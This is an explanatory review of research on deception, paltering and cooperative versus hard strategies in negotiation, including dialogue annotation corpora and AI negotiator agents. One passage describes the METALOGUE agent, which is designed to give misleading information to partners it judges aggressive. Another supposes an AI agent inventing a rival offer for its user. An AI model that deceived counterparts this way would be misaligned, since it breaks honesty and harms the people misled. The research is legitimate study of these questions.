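Rates of deception also vary across negotiation studies. Besides the 28% in the common-interest experiment, Rogers and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which over a third of experienced negotiators engaged in deception, and a 2005 study in which 53% of negotiators lied. The studies differ in their temptations to lie, their definitions of deception, and their participants. Most studies suggest that men negotiate less ethically than women, but the difference ranges from small to large, according to Nohe and colleagues (2022).

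### The risks of misleading with the truth

If people dislike lying more than they dislike taking money, they should be drawn to paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements. Rogers and colleagues tested this in the 2017 version of their work on paltering. They surveyed 184 executives on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School, and 52% said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations. 57% said they deceived by omission that often, but only 21% said they told outright lies. Only 32% regarded their paltering as honest, compared with 80% in the 2014 version.

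The survey's data deserve some caution. Three co-authors said in *Living #49*, a page on the website Many Co-Authors, that Francesca Gino, one of the paper's five authors, helped collect them. Data Colada has reported evidence of fraud in other papers that Gino co-authored, which Gino denies. The same three co-authors said that Gino did not collect data for any of the paper's experiments, and the fourth did not know.

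In one of those experiments, 550 online participants imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Half of the participants could tell the truth or lie by saying the car had never had problems. The rest could tell the truth or palter by replying that the car drove smoothly and had started the previous week at −5°F. An honest answer gave a 30% chance of earning a $1 bonus, the palter 60% and the lie 80%. Although the lie was more likely to earn the bonus, only 55% of participants who could lie did so, compared with 71% of those who could palter.

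A face-to-face experiment measured what negotiators could gain by paltering. Eighty students played the owners of a piece of land that was worth much more if the buyer planned commercial development. Trained assistants played the buyers, who always planned commercial development. When asked about their plans, some buyers told the truth, some claimed they planned to build homes, and the palterers replied, "We have only ever developed residential property before."

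The lowest price the owners would accept averaged $53.6 million among those who heard the truth, $45.2 million among those who heard the lie, and $46.5 million among those who heard the palter. The difference between the lie and the palter was not significant, so the palter was about as effective as the lie.

Paltering was also about as damaging as lying once the owners found out. Before they learned of the buyer's plans, they trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally. Afterwards, they rated the truthful buyers' honesty at 6.0 out of 7, the palterers' at 3.0 and the liars' at 2.3. Their willingness to negotiate with the same person again fell by about 2 points on the 7-point scale for both palterers and liars.

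Those buyers followed a script, so the researchers also had 98 pairs of participants negotiate over the land in an online chat. They instructed some buyers to palter about their plans and others to answer honestly. Among the pairs that reached a deal, buyers in the paltering group made $1.6 million more profit. But 15% of the paltering group failed to agree, compared with 2% of the honest group. When failed negotiations were included, average profits were almost identical, at $10.6 million and $10.5 million.

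The evidence that paltering causes negotiations to fail is fairly weak. Only eight pairs failed to agree, and a fifth of the buyers told to be honest paltered anyway. When the researchers regrouped the pairs by what the buyers had said, 6 of 48 negotiations with a palter failed, compared with 2 of 28 honest ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison by instruction is fairer because it does not depend on which buyers chose to follow their instructions.

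Palterers also underestimated how harshly others would judge them. In the chat experiment, paltering buyers rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, but sellers who had learned the truth rated it at 2.8. In a study with 255 participants, those who imagined paltering in reply to a direct question about a car's engine rated themselves less ethical than those who imagined volunteering the same statement.

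Deceived people may retaliate as well as walk away. In Brandts and Charness's *Truth or Consequences*, one player announced an intended move before both players moved at the same time. People were more willing to punish an unfair move when it followed a deceptive message than when it didn't.

In *Does Hoodwinking Others Pay?*, Van Zant, Kennedy and Kray studied undetected deception in four experiments and found that guilt and other psychological harms to the deceiver outweighed any pleasure in getting away with it. The difference was larger when more money was at stake. This may help explain why so many people in these experiments passed up profitable lies, though others still told them.

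### Lying to machines and through them

People might feel less guilt about misleading a machine because it loses nothing it cares about. In the Diplomacy games, players marked a larger share of their messages to Cicero as lies than of their messages to human players, but they did not break commitments to it more often. Cicero also played and wrote differently from the human players, which could explain the difference in marked lies.

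The Game of Nines experiments do not show whether people exaggerate their minimums more or less to software than to other people. Players exaggerated considerably, but everyone who declared a minimum was facing software. Stevens and colleagues had people play each other in a second experiment, where players chose from a fixed set of statements about offers and could not declare a minimum share. A proper test would give people the same limits and the same opportunity to lie, and vary only whether they believed that the opponent was human.

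There is stronger evidence that people become less honest when a machine acts for them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants earned more by reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could instead give a machine a general goal, somewhere between maximising accuracy and maximising profit, fewer than one in five chose full honesty. Setting a general goal let them profit from false reports without making or explicitly requesting them.

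A negotiator who tells an AI agent to get the best possible price is in a similar position, because the agent might invent a rival offer that the negotiator never mentioned. But a lie in bargaining has a human victim, and Gneezy's senders lied less when the victim had more to lose. A die-rolling task cannot show whether people would be as restrained when they delegate the bargaining to an agent.

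## How cooperative and non-cooperative strategies are identified in bargaining dialogues

In the experiments on false limits and preferences, researchers checked single claims against known facts. A strategy spans a whole conversation, so researchers have to infer it from many questions, offers and refusals, most of which are neither true nor false. The methods come from dialogue researchers, who long assumed that speakers cooperate with each other.

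### Conversation without shared goals

That assumption comes largely from the philosopher Paul Grice, who explained how listeners understand more than a speaker literally says. If someone asks whether all the students passed an exam and the teacher replies "Some passed", most people conclude that not all of them did. They can reason that a helpful teacher would have said "all" if that were true. Philosophers call such an unstated message an implicature. In *Strategic conversation*, Asher and Lascarides (2013) argue that this reasoning requires a strong form of cooperation, in which the speaker adopts the listener's goal of learning the answer. People who are bargaining or bluffing often do not share that goal.

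Their main example is a court case in which a prosecutor asked Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that the company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but it falsely suggested that he had never had one himself. The prosecutor had evidence of Bronston's account, so he had no reason to think Bronston was cooperating. On a strict reading of Grice, he should have treated the reply as no more of an answer than "I'm six feet tall". But he took it as a "no" and prosecuted Bronston for perjury. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction.

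Asher and Lascarides conclude that people can talk as a cooperative person would without sharing the other side's aims. They call this rhetorical cooperativity. Bronston, for example, gave a reply that sounded like an answer. Listeners draw the same implicatures from such a speaker as from a sincere one, but those implicatures are less safe to rely on. *Indirect answers and cooperation*, a commentary on an earlier version of their work, keeps more of Grice's theory, arguing that cooperation in the use of language remains essential even when people want different things.

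The theory soon led to work on bargaining. *Developing a corpus of strategic conversation in The Settlers of Catan* (Afantenos and colleagues, 2012) describes a pilot collection of annotated online chats from a board game in which players trade resources such as wool and ore, but only one can win. A player who needs ore has reason to say so, because otherwise nobody may offer any, but also has reason to hide it, because rivals who know may demand more in return or refuse to trade. The researchers wanted to see how conversations proceed when speakers' motives diverge.

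A group at the University of Southern California had built virtual people for military training who treated everyone as a trusted teammate with the same goals. In *A Virtual Human Dialogue Model for Non-Team Interaction* (2008), Traum, Swartout and colleagues extended the software to people who might be neutral or hostile. Their virtual doctor runs a clinic near a planned military operation. A human trainee, playing an army captain, must persuade him to move the clinic without making threats or revealing the operation. The doctor can try to avoid the negotiation, treat it as a contest to win, or look for a deal that suits both sides, and he switches between these approaches as the conversation develops.

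In this model, a statement commits the speaker to a claim but does not automatically change what the listener believes. The doctor decides whether to believe the captain using a trust score with three components. Solidarity rises when the captain's statements fit the doctor's goals, credibility rises when they fit the doctor's beliefs, and familiarity rises when the captain is polite. Honesty can therefore hurt the captain's chances of persuading the doctor. In one sample conversation, the doctor asks whether the captain is going to attack, the captain truthfully says yes, and the doctor soon breaks off the talks. In another, the captain says he cannot disclose more, then offers transport and supplies, and the doctor agrees to move. The designers programmed these reactions, so the conversations illustrate a theory of trust and are not evidence about real doctors. They do show why a model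 of negotiation needs to treat honesty and helpfulness separately.

Some speakers break the ordinary rules of conversation, as when a politician ignores an interviewer's question. Plüss and Piwek (2016), in *Measuring Non-cooperation in Dialogue*, call this linguistic non-cooperation and distinguish it from non-cooperation in the task itself. A negotiator who promptly answers every question with "no" is linguistically cooperative but may concede nothing. Most research on bargaining concerns non-cooperation in the task. Plüss and Piwek measured linguistic non-cooperation in six political interviews. Annotators labeled what each remark did, and a program then counted departures from the rules for an interviewer or a politician. The annotators did not have to decide who was being cooperative, so other researchers could apply different rules to the same labels.

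### The METALOGUE corpus

The EU-funded METALOGUE project aimed to build a system that could take one side of a spoken negotiation. Petukhova, Stevens and colleagues first recorded people doing the task, as described in *Modelling Multi-Issue Bargaining Dialogues* (2016). Sixteen undergraduates aged 19 to 25 took part in 50 dialogues, which lasted about eight hours in total and contained about 4,000 speaking turns.

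The scenario came from Athens, where many people had refused to obey a new anti-smoking law. One student represented the city council and the other represented small businesses. They had to settle four issues: where to ban smoking, how to run a publicity campaign, how much to raise tobacco taxes and how to enforce the rules. The first two issues had four options each and the others had five, so there were 400 possible deals. The students could also withdraw from earlier agreements or end the talks without a deal.

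Each student received a card with every option coloured by value on a nine-point scale. Brighter blues marked better options, and brighter reds or oranges marked worse ones. The colours left the students slightly unsure how much each option was worth, as people usually are outside the laboratory. Students could not show their cards to the other side, but the researchers knew what was on both sides' cards.

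To annotate the recordings, the team started from ISO 24617-2, an international standard for labelling dialogue acts, which are the things people do by speaking, such as asking, informing or accepting. Under the standard, one utterance can perform several acts at once. For example, "Okay, but what about taxes?" shows that the speaker has understood, changes the subject and asks a question. In the corpus, 47.6% of dialogue acts dealt with the negotiation itself, 18.7% signalled how well the speaker was following, as "uh-huh" does, and 14.9% organised the discussion.

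The standard labels were too general for bargaining. If one student asks for another's opinion on the smoking ban and the second student names a place, the standard labels mark the exchange as a question and an answer. A negotiator needs to know that the first student asked for an offer and the second made one, so the team added labels for negotiation moves, such as making an offer, declining one or agreeing on a deal.

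An offer in this sense may commit the speaker to very little. In the 2017 paper on the same corpus, Petukhova and colleagues distinguished five levels of commitment. A question commits the speaker to nothing, and stating a preference commits them only slightly. A suggestion shows that they would consider an option, a tentative or conditional offer binds them weakly, and a final offer binds them strongly. In the table, an invented exchange is labelled with these levels and the moves from the 2016 paper.

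| Utterance | Dialogue act | Negotiation move | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council asks, "Where should we ban smoking?" | question | request for an offer | none |
| The businesses reply, "We'd prefer a ban on public transport only." | statement of preference | offer | slight |
| The council asks, "Could we add the parks?" | suggestion | counter-offer | willing to consider |
| The businesses answer, "Yes, if you leave tobacco taxes alone." | conditional offer | offer | weak |
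| The council concludes, "Agreed: transport and parks, and no tax rise." | final acceptance | deal | strong |

The choice of labels has a large effect on the counts. Offers made up 28.7% of all moves in the 2016 paper and 75% in the 2017 one. The 2016 paper treated requesting, accepting and declining an offer as separate moves, and these three together with offers made up 68.7% of its total. In the 2017 paper, the dialogue act recorded what the speaker was doing and the move recorded only the subject, so a question about the smoking ban and an acceptance of it could both have "offer" as their content. This difference in labelling probably explains most of the increase.

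Wording is another clue to strategy. Petukhova and colleagues report that negotiators often show cooperation by saying what they would like or are able to do, and may show non-cooperation by saying what they dislike or cannot do. Of negotiators' statements about the task, 49% expressed a preference or an ability and about 4% expressed dislike or inability, so openly negative wording is too rare to identify most uncooperative negotiators.

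A refusal can also be the start of cooperation. In one dialogue from the corpus, a student proposed an option for all four issues within the first 30 seconds. The second student replied that this was a "bit difficult for me", which the annotators labelled as declining an offer. The second student then suggested looking for a solution together and offered to start with "the worst points for me". The first label alone doesn't show that this student went on to volunteer information about preferences.

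### Inferring a partner's strategy

Researchers have often distinguished five negotiating styles: competing, collaborating, compromising, avoiding and accommodating. Petukhova and colleagues reduced these to two strategies. In their account, cooperative negotiators share their preferences, ask about the other side's if necessary, and look for trades. They favour the options with the highest combined value for both parties.

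Non-cooperative negotiators withhold their preferences because they fear sharing them would weaken their position, or they mislead the other side about what they want. They state their ideal offer and insist on it, seldom ask questions, and often ignore the other side's questions. They make very small concessions or threaten to leave. If the other side threatens to leave, they give in only when the deal would still earn them a good number of points.

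The 2017 paper illustrates the difference with two replies to the same suggestion. The council asks whether they could at least ban smoking on public transport, an option that the businesses find acceptable but would not choose. A cooperative representative replies, "I think we can live with that." A non-cooperative one replies, "It's not possible for me." The second reply is false, because the businesses could accept the ban. If the ban had been unacceptable to them, the same reply would have been honest, so a reader needs the preference card as well as the transcript to tell the two cases apart.

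The METALOGUE software has to judge its partner without seeing that card. It starts out neutral and asks for the partner's preferences. After that, it relies on a store of remembered situations, called instances, each of which links a position in a negotiation to a strategy and a suitable move. The 2016 paper gives this example:

| What the instance records | Value |
|---|---|
| Strategy | cooperative |
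| Worth of the agent's current offer to the agent | 4 points |
| Worth of the partner's offer to the agent | 1 point |
| Worth of the agent's next-best option to the agent | 2 points |
| Agent's satisfaction, from −10 to +10 | 0 |
| Partner's last move | concession |
| Move to make now | concession |

When the partner makes a move, the agent retrieves the instance that best fits the current situation, giving extra weight to those it has used often or recently. For example, after the partner makes a concession, the agent may recall that a cooperative negotiator with other good options will explore them before insisting on the current one. It infers that the partner is cooperative and likes several of the options. The agent is then more likely to retrieve cooperative moves of its own, such as returning the concession, sharing information or asking another question. If the partner seems aggressive,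 the agent withholds information or gives misleading information, holds its position and issues ultimatums.

A deceptive partner could exploit this method. The agent records a concession when the partner moves to an option that seems worth less to that partner, but it has to estimate what each option is worth to them. In the earlier example, the job candidate pretends to want a July start and then "gives in" and accepts June. An agent that believed the pretence would record a concession, conclude that the candidate was cooperative and offer a concession in return. The agent could also wrongly judge an honest partner non-cooperative when they keep refusing because they have few acceptable options.

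Petukhova and colleagues later had 28 politicians and government workers negotiate with the agent. Cooperative actions made up 51% of the people's task-related actions, compared with 39% when people negotiated with each other. The researchers suggest that people may have been more competitive with other humans. But the human pairs appear to have been the students from the original recordings, so age and experience could also explain the difference. The system also misheard or misinterpreted some of what people said.

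### Nine labels in the campsite negotiations

Chawla and colleagues labelled strategies in individual messages from the CaSiNo campsite conversations rather than classifying whole negotiators. They defined nine labels, five for prosocial strategies, which promote the common good or the partner's interests, and four for proself strategies, which promote the speaker's own interests. A message could have several labels, and a message with no evident strategy counted as non-strategic.

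Three members of the research team annotated 4,615 messages from 396 of the 1,030 dialogues. To test whether they applied the labels consistently, all three labelled the same ten dialogues. The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. The last column gives the F1 score of a program the team trained to recognise each label.

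| Label | What the speaker does | Type | Messages | Agreement | Program's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | chats about other things | prosocial | 1,054 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Empathy | responds kindly to the partner's situation | prosocial | 254 | 0.42 | not tested |
| Coordination | proposes a trade or working together | prosocial | 579 | 0.42 | not tested |
| No need | says they can do without an item | prosocial | 196 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
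| Elicit preference | asks what the partner wants | prosocial | 377 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Undervalue partner | plays down the partner's needs | proself | 131 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Vouch fairness | appeals to fairness for their own benefit | proself | 439 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Self need | argues that they need an item | proself | 964 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Other need | argues that someone with them needs it | proself | 409 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

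The annotators agreed well on most labels, but much less on empathy and coordination. Greetings are easy to recognise, but it is harder to decide whether "maybe we can split that" is an attempt to cooperate or just another offer. Chawla and colleagues considered the empathy and coordination labels too subjective and left them out of their analysis. This omission is serious because proposing a trade that helps both sides is central to most definitions of cooperation.

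The program did worst at detecting when a player was giving up an item or playing down the partner's needs. Annotators agreed on these two labels, but the labels applied to only about 4% and 3% of messages, so the program had few examples to learn from. When the team trained a separate program for each label, the F1 scores for these two were 0.16 and 0.20. Training one program on all seven labels, with some further refinements, raised them to 0.46 and 0.47. That program labelled 70% of messages entirely correctly, though a program that never assigned any label would have been right for about 40%.

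Those scores date from 2021 and come from BERT, a language model that is tiny by 2026 standards, so they are a poor guide to how well current models would do. Newer models can often follow written definitions with few or no examples, which should help most with the rare labels. Even a better model would have no reliable standard to learn from where the annotators disagreed, as they did over coordination.

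Some of the labels also conflict with the METALOGUE definitions. If a camper says, "We get cold easily, so we'd like more firewood", the CaSiNo annotators would mark it as self need, which is a proself strategy. Petukhova and colleagues treat sharing a preference as cooperative. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the camper is arguing for a larger share while giving the partner useful information. But a researcher who pooled the two datasets would count the same behaviour as cooperative in one and self-interested in the other.

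People also adapt to each other. In the campsite data, players who often used a strategy tended to have partners who did so too. The correlation was 0.77 for small talk, 0.36 for self need and 0.17 for asking about preferences. A player's labels may therefore reflect the partner's behaviour as well as the player's own intentions.

### Speakers who block progress

Labels of this kind require someone to decide in advance what uncooperative talk sounds like. Another approach is to look at its effects, on the theory that a conversation with an uncooperative person makes less progress. Sicilia, Maidment and colleagues (2022) developed this idea mathematically in *Modeling Non-Cooperative Dialogue* and tested it in a guessing game. One player knows which object in a picture is the target, and the other tries to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. The researchers paid people to answer the questions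 and mislead an automated questioner, and collected 3,746 games.

Questioners with deceptive partners found the right object in only 19% of games, compared with 52% for similar questioners with honest partners. Some deceivers always reversed the true answer, and others answered as if a different object were the target. In 19% of the games, the deceiver used the crudest strategy, giving the same answer to every question.

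The theory asks how well a questioner could tell the deceivers from the honest players. Suppose it has two ways of guessing the object, one that trusts the answers and one that allows for lies. When the two lead to different objects, the questioner can suspect deception. If *p* is the share of games with a deceiver, then, apart from a margin that shrinks as the number of games grows, the error in spotting deceivers is at most

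*p* + wary error − [*p* × trusting error with deceivers − (1 − *p*) × trusting error with honest players]

The wary error is the share of all games in which the wary method picks the wrong object. Suppose half the players are deceivers. The trusting method is wrong in 90% of games with deceivers and 10% of games with honest players, or 45% and 5% of all games. The wary method is wrong in 20% and 10%, or 15% of all games. The limit is 0.5 + 0.15 − (0.45 − 0.05) = 0.25, so the questioner can learn to identify deceivers with an error of at most 25%, compared with 50% if it assumed everyone was honest.

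The bracketed part of the formula grows when deceivers do more damage, so the most harmful ones should be the easiest to detect. This holds only if the questioner has a second, more cautious method of guessing. If it has only one, the limit can't fall below *p*, which the questioner could achieve by trusting everyone. In the experiments, the questioners still chose the wrong object in about three-quarters of games with simulated deceivers. Sicilia and colleagues used the formula mainly to decide how to train a questioner rather than to predict its exact error.

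The researchers concluded that a questioner should concentrate on finding the object, because good questions would also expose deceivers. The experiments supported this. A questioner rewarded only for finding objects also identified deceivers better than one without this extra training, while rewarding it only for identifying deceivers made it poor at finding objects.

The idea is harder to apply to bargaining than to the guessing game, where there is a correct answer and everyone who hides it is an opponent. Two honest negotiators may make no progress because no deal would satisfy both. A deceptive negotiator usually wants a deal and may work hard to reach one. The job candidate's false concession speeds up the agreement, so a detector based on blocked progress would probably miss it.

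### Tough but honest, friendly but deceptive

The METALOGUE definition of a non-cooperative negotiator combines withholding preferences, giving false ones and insisting on a position. These can serve the same purpose, but a negotiator can do any one of them without the others. Suppose the small businesses care most about avoiding a tax rise, though they could survive one of 5%, and do not mind a smoking ban in parks. Their representative could take any of four approaches.

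| | Looks for a trade | Insists on a position |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | "Taxes matter most to us. What matters most to you? We could accept a ban in parks if taxes stay the same." | "We could survive a 5% tax rise, but we won't sign any deal that includes one." |
| **Deceptive** | "A ban in parks would hurt us badly. We'd accept it to help you, if you leave taxes alone and allow vending machines." | "Any tax rise would bankrupt our members, so there is nothing to discuss." |

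The honest but insistent representative gives the council accurate information and no concessions. The METALOGUE agent would probably respond to the refusal by becoming aggressive, even though the council could trust everything this person said about the businesses' preferences. The friendly deceiver acknowledges the council's wishes and proposes a trade, which would count as prosocial in CaSiNo. Under the METALOGUE definitions, this person is cooperative in seeking a trade but non-cooperative in misrepresenting a preference. Friendliness can also precede a betrayal, as it does between some allies in Diplomacy.

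Withholding information does not fit neatly into either row. Traum's captain tells the doctor openly that he cannot disclose more, so the doctor knows something is missing and can allow for it. A representative who lets the council keep believing that a park ban would be costly, and gains a concession for it, deceives the council by staying silent. An annotator who recorded only that both speakers withheld information would miss this difference.

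Separating honesty from cooperativeness would require two sets of labels. Annotators can judge from a transcript whether someone asks questions, proposes trades or refuses to compromise, but it gives them little basis for judging whether a statement is true. Seven annotators rated the accuracy of the information in replies from the political interviews that Plüss and Piwek studied. They agreed 97% of the time, yet their alpha was −0.01, no better than chance. They were instructed to treat a statement as accurate unless they had evidence against it, so they marked nearly everything accurate and seldom agreed on the exceptions.

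The private preferences in the bargaining datasets offer a better check, but none of the nine CaSiNo labels uses them. When the camper who ranked water last called it "a little important", the message was labeled "coordination", just as a fully candid proposal to share would have been.

A message can also convey a true preference but give a false reason for it. Chawla and colleagues asked players to think of reasons for their assigned rankings, based on their own experience of camping. A player who ranks food first might say that the children on the trip need more of it, despite having no children.

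## Whether cooperative or non-cooperative strategies get better results

A non-cooperative strategy can win better terms and still earn less overall. Suppose the bicycle's owner, who would accept as little as $60, bargains hard and gets $90, but only 60% of buyers agree. A more accommodating owner gets $80 from 95% of buyers. The hard bargainer gains $30 on each sale, compared with $20 for the accommodating owner, but averages $18 per buyer, compared with $19, once the average includes buyers who walk away.

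Researchers can measure success by a negotiator's own points, the two sides' joint points, the chance of a deal, the partner's satisfaction, or how the same people do when they negotiate again. Joint points are of little use in a price negotiation, because every sale of the bicycle creates the same total gain of $40. They are useful when the parties bargain over several issues and can miss a trade that would help both.

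### Strategies and scores in the campsite negotiations

After each campsite negotiation, players rated their satisfaction with the outcome and their liking for their partner on five-point scales. Chawla and colleagues correlated these ratings and the players' scores with how often each player used seven of the labelled strategies. In the table, an asterisk marks correlations that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.05).

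| Strategy | Own points | Partner's points | Joint points | Own satisfaction | Partner's satisfaction | Partner's liking for the player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.02 | 0.09* | 0.07 | 0.13* |
| No need | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.08* | 0.09* |
| Elicit preference | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Undervalue partner | 0.01 | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.13* | −0.15* |
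| Vouch fairness | −0.08* | −0.09* | −0.14* | −0.16* | −0.19* | −0.18* |
| Self need | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.06 | −0.09* | −0.09* |
| Other need | −0.05 | −0.17* | −0.18* | −0.10* | −0.16* | −0.11* |

Chawla and colleagues' conclusion that prosocial strategies achieve more favourable outcomes fairly describes the ratings but not the points. None of the three prosocial strategies in the table correlated significantly with either player's points. Among the proself strategies, only appeals to fairness correlated significantly with lower points for the player who used them. Players who belittled their partner's needs scored about as well as anyone else, though their partners liked them less.

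All of these correlations are weak. The largest one involving points is between arguing on someone else's behalf and joint points, and it accounts for about 3% of the variation in joint points. A few failed negotiations could explain much of this correlation, because a pair that walks away gets only 10 points together, while a pair that divides all the packages gets between 30 and 42, depending on their preferences and how well they trade. Players walked away in 36 of the 1,030 dialogues.

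Poor prospects may also lead players to appeal to fairness, rather than the reverse. One example of such an appeal is "That would leave me with no water," which a player says after receiving a bad offer. Chawla and colleagues checked that the results held when they accounted for how far the two players' preferences differed, but this does not rule out that explanation, because the players chose what to say as the negotiation unfolded.

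Satisfaction is also an imperfect measure of success. Players who scored more were more satisfied (a correlation of 0.38), but their partners were also slightly more satisfied (0.11). Some players were happy with a poor score because they found their partner's reasons for wanting the items convincing. An invented reason could have the same effect if the player believed it.

### People bargaining with the METALOGUE agent

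The METALOGUE researchers compared negotiations between two people with negotiations between a person and the researchers' software agent. Petukhova and colleagues reported most of the results in 2017, and *Towards Integration of Cognitive Models in Dialogue Management* (Malchanau, Petukhova and Bunt, 2019) gives the number of dialogues.

| | Two people | Person and agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | 25 | 185 |
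| Average length | 5 min 51 s | 9 min 37 s |
| Agreements | 78% | 66% |
| Pareto-optimal deals | 61% | 60% |
| Negative deals | 21% | 16% |
| Cooperative actions | 39% | 51% |

People acted more cooperatively with the agent and accepted fewer negative deals, which are deals that leave a person with a net loss, usually because they conceded too much. But they also reached fewer agreements and found Pareto-optimal deals no more often.

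This is poor evidence about cooperation, because the two groups probably also differed in age and experience. Petukhova and colleagues attributed most of the missing agreements to the system's mistakes in recognising and interpreting speech. The system got more than a fifth of the words wrong during the evaluation.

Malchanau and colleagues also asked the agent's human partners how effective the negotiation had been. Their answers correlated at 0.39 with how cooperatively they had acted and at 0.28 with how close the deal was to Pareto-optimal. The correlation with the points they earned was only 0.19 and not statistically significant. People who cooperate may feel successful regardless of how many points they earn.

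### Experiments that assign a hard or soft strategy

Researchers can rule out the possibility that a losing position causes tough talk by deciding in advance who will be tough. Many experiments on price bargaining do this. *Being tough or being nice?* (Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues, 2014) combined 34 studies of hard bargaining, which means demanding a lot and conceding little, and soft bargaining, which means conceding more readily in the hope that the other side will do the same. According to *Negotiation strategies*, a press summary of the work, these were experiments with more than 7,000 participants in total.

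Hard bargainers got better economic results, while soft bargainers got better results on relationships and feelings. The evidence on money is more extensive, with 135 measured effects compared with 30 for the social outcomes. Hard bargainers did best when:

- the two sides could see each other
- the opponent was male
- the negotiators had instructions to maximise their own results
- they knew the range of prices that both sides could accept.

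The researchers suggested that dominance is easier to signal face to face, and that someone who knows the other side's limit can safely push closer to it. These conditions are less certain than the main result because they come largely from comparing experiments that also differed in other ways.

Hüffmeier and colleagues expected soft bargaining to do better when a failed negotiation was likely and costly, but it did not. Their results apply only to distributive bargaining, where one side's gain is the other's loss, so they cannot show whether hard bargainers miss trades that would help both sides.

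A tough tone can get better results than a friendly one, even when the first offer is the same. Jeong and colleagues' *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive* compares "warm and friendly" messages with "tough and firm" ones that made the same first offer. In the field experiment, as described by the health care research firm Advisory Board (2019), a research assistant asked 775 people selling smartphones online for a discount, using a randomly assigned tone. The tough messages won larger discounts. In a laboratory negotiation over an antique sugar bowl, friendly buyers paid about 15% more on average than tough ones, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022).

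The two styles differed mainly in length and politeness, so a tough message need not contain a threat or a lie. The result therefore supports being brief and firm in a one-off purchase, but it is not evidence that withholding or falsifying preferences helps.

*The Effects of Emotional Expressions in Negotiation*, by Sharma, Elfenbein and colleagues, combined 64 studies and found that showing anger or other negative emotions generally led the other side to concede more but trust less.

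### The cost of failed deals

Hard bargaining can also prevent a deal, and laboratory studies may understate this risk. *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses* (Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier, 2023) points out that many experiments reward people for agreeing or leave failed negotiations out of the analysis. In the bicycle example, leaving out the failures would make the hard bargainer look 50% better than the accommodating one.

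Three earlier experiments tested whether small or delayed concessions cause negotiations to fail. Two found that they did, and one found no clear difference. Each had only 16 to 24 participants per condition, and the participants exchanged numbers but could not argue their case. Mertes and colleagues had people negotiate with a trained assistant who followed a set pattern of concessions. Small concessions clearly made failure more likely. They made people angry and led them to conclude that the other side did not really want a deal.

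Ambitious first offers carry the same risk. In *A Threefold Meta-Analysis of Economic First-Offer Effects*, more ambitious offers improved the final outcome by about 1.3 standard deviations, a very large effect, though results varied widely between studies. In two experiments with 2,121 participants in *The Power and Peril of First Offers in Negotiations*, ambitious offers again improved the terms but caused more failed deals and left the other side less satisfied. Both the benefits and the drawbacks were smaller when there were more issues to negotiate.

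That last finding may help explain why these experiments and the campsite data differ on points. Both suggest that tough behaviour harms the relationship, but hard bargainers in the experiments earned more money, while campers who used proself strategies scored no more points than others. The campers negotiated over three kinds of item, so they could gain by finding a good trade as well as by holding out. The CaSiNo labels also describe what campers argue, not what they concede, and a camper who pleads for firewood can still give most of it away.

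Chawla and colleagues note that ill feeling from one negotiation can hurt results in the next. In the land-sale experiment, people who learned that a buyer had misled them became much less willing to deal with that buyer again. These findings show why toughness might lead to worse results over time, but they do not measure how much worse.

### Answering in kind

A negotiator can switch strategies to match the other side, answering cooperation with cooperation and toughness with toughness. If the buyer raises an offer by $5, a matching seller lowers the price by about $5, and if the buyer refuses to move, so does the seller. The METALOGUE agent does this when it judges its partner to be cooperative or aggressive.

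Hüffmeier and colleagues found that soft bargainers earned the most when they accurately matched the other side's concessions. A seller who keeps lowering the price without getting anything back gives the buyer no reason to offer more.

People often resemble their negotiation partners, as the campers did, but this does not prove that they are responding to each other. Two campers who both rank firewood first have the same reason to argue for it, so their messages could be similar because of the conflict itself.

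Mertes and colleagues tested whether small concessions cause deals to fail because they break the social norm of returning a favour or because they leave less for the other side. The second explanation fitted their results better. Refusing to match a concession may therefore be less risky than refusing to offer acceptable terms.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that automated negotiators could match prosocial behaviour but not proself behaviour. This might avoid a spiral in which each side gets tougher in response to the other. They based the suggestion on the correlations they found and did not test it.

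### Warm and dominant AI negotiators

A competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson et al., 2025), tested many more strategies. It invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for an AI negotiator. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model now far behind the best systems. Each agent faced every other agent in three tasks: buying a chair, agreeing on a lease and negotiating a job offer. This produced about 120,000 negotiations.

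A second language model rated how strongly each set of instructions emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness, empathy and an understanding of the other side's needs. Agents with warmer instructions reached deals more often and left better impressions on their counterparts. In the negotiations over several issues, they also earned more points and created more joint value.

When Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than others, dominant agents claimed more value, and warmth no longer had a significant effect on joint value. The warm agents' advantage thus came mainly from avoiding failed negotiations.

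Comparing average points per completed deal can make a warm agent look worse than a cold one even when it does at least as well against every counterpart. Suppose both agents earn 50 points from each of eight easy counterparts. With two difficult counterparts, the warm agent makes deals worth 20 points each, while the cold agent makes no deal and earns nothing. The warm agent averages 44 points per deal and the cold agent 50, although the warm agent earns 440 points in total and the cold agent 400. Some of the apparent disadvantage of warmth may come from deals that a colder agent would never have made.

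This is better causal evidence than the campsite data in one respect. The participants wrote the instructions before the negotiations began, and every agent faced the same field of opponents, so a bad position could not have made an agent's instructions warm or cold. But nobody assigned warmth at random. Participants who asked for it may have been better negotiators or written better instructions in other ways. The winning entry combined conventional advice on preparing for a negotiation with techniques specific to AI.

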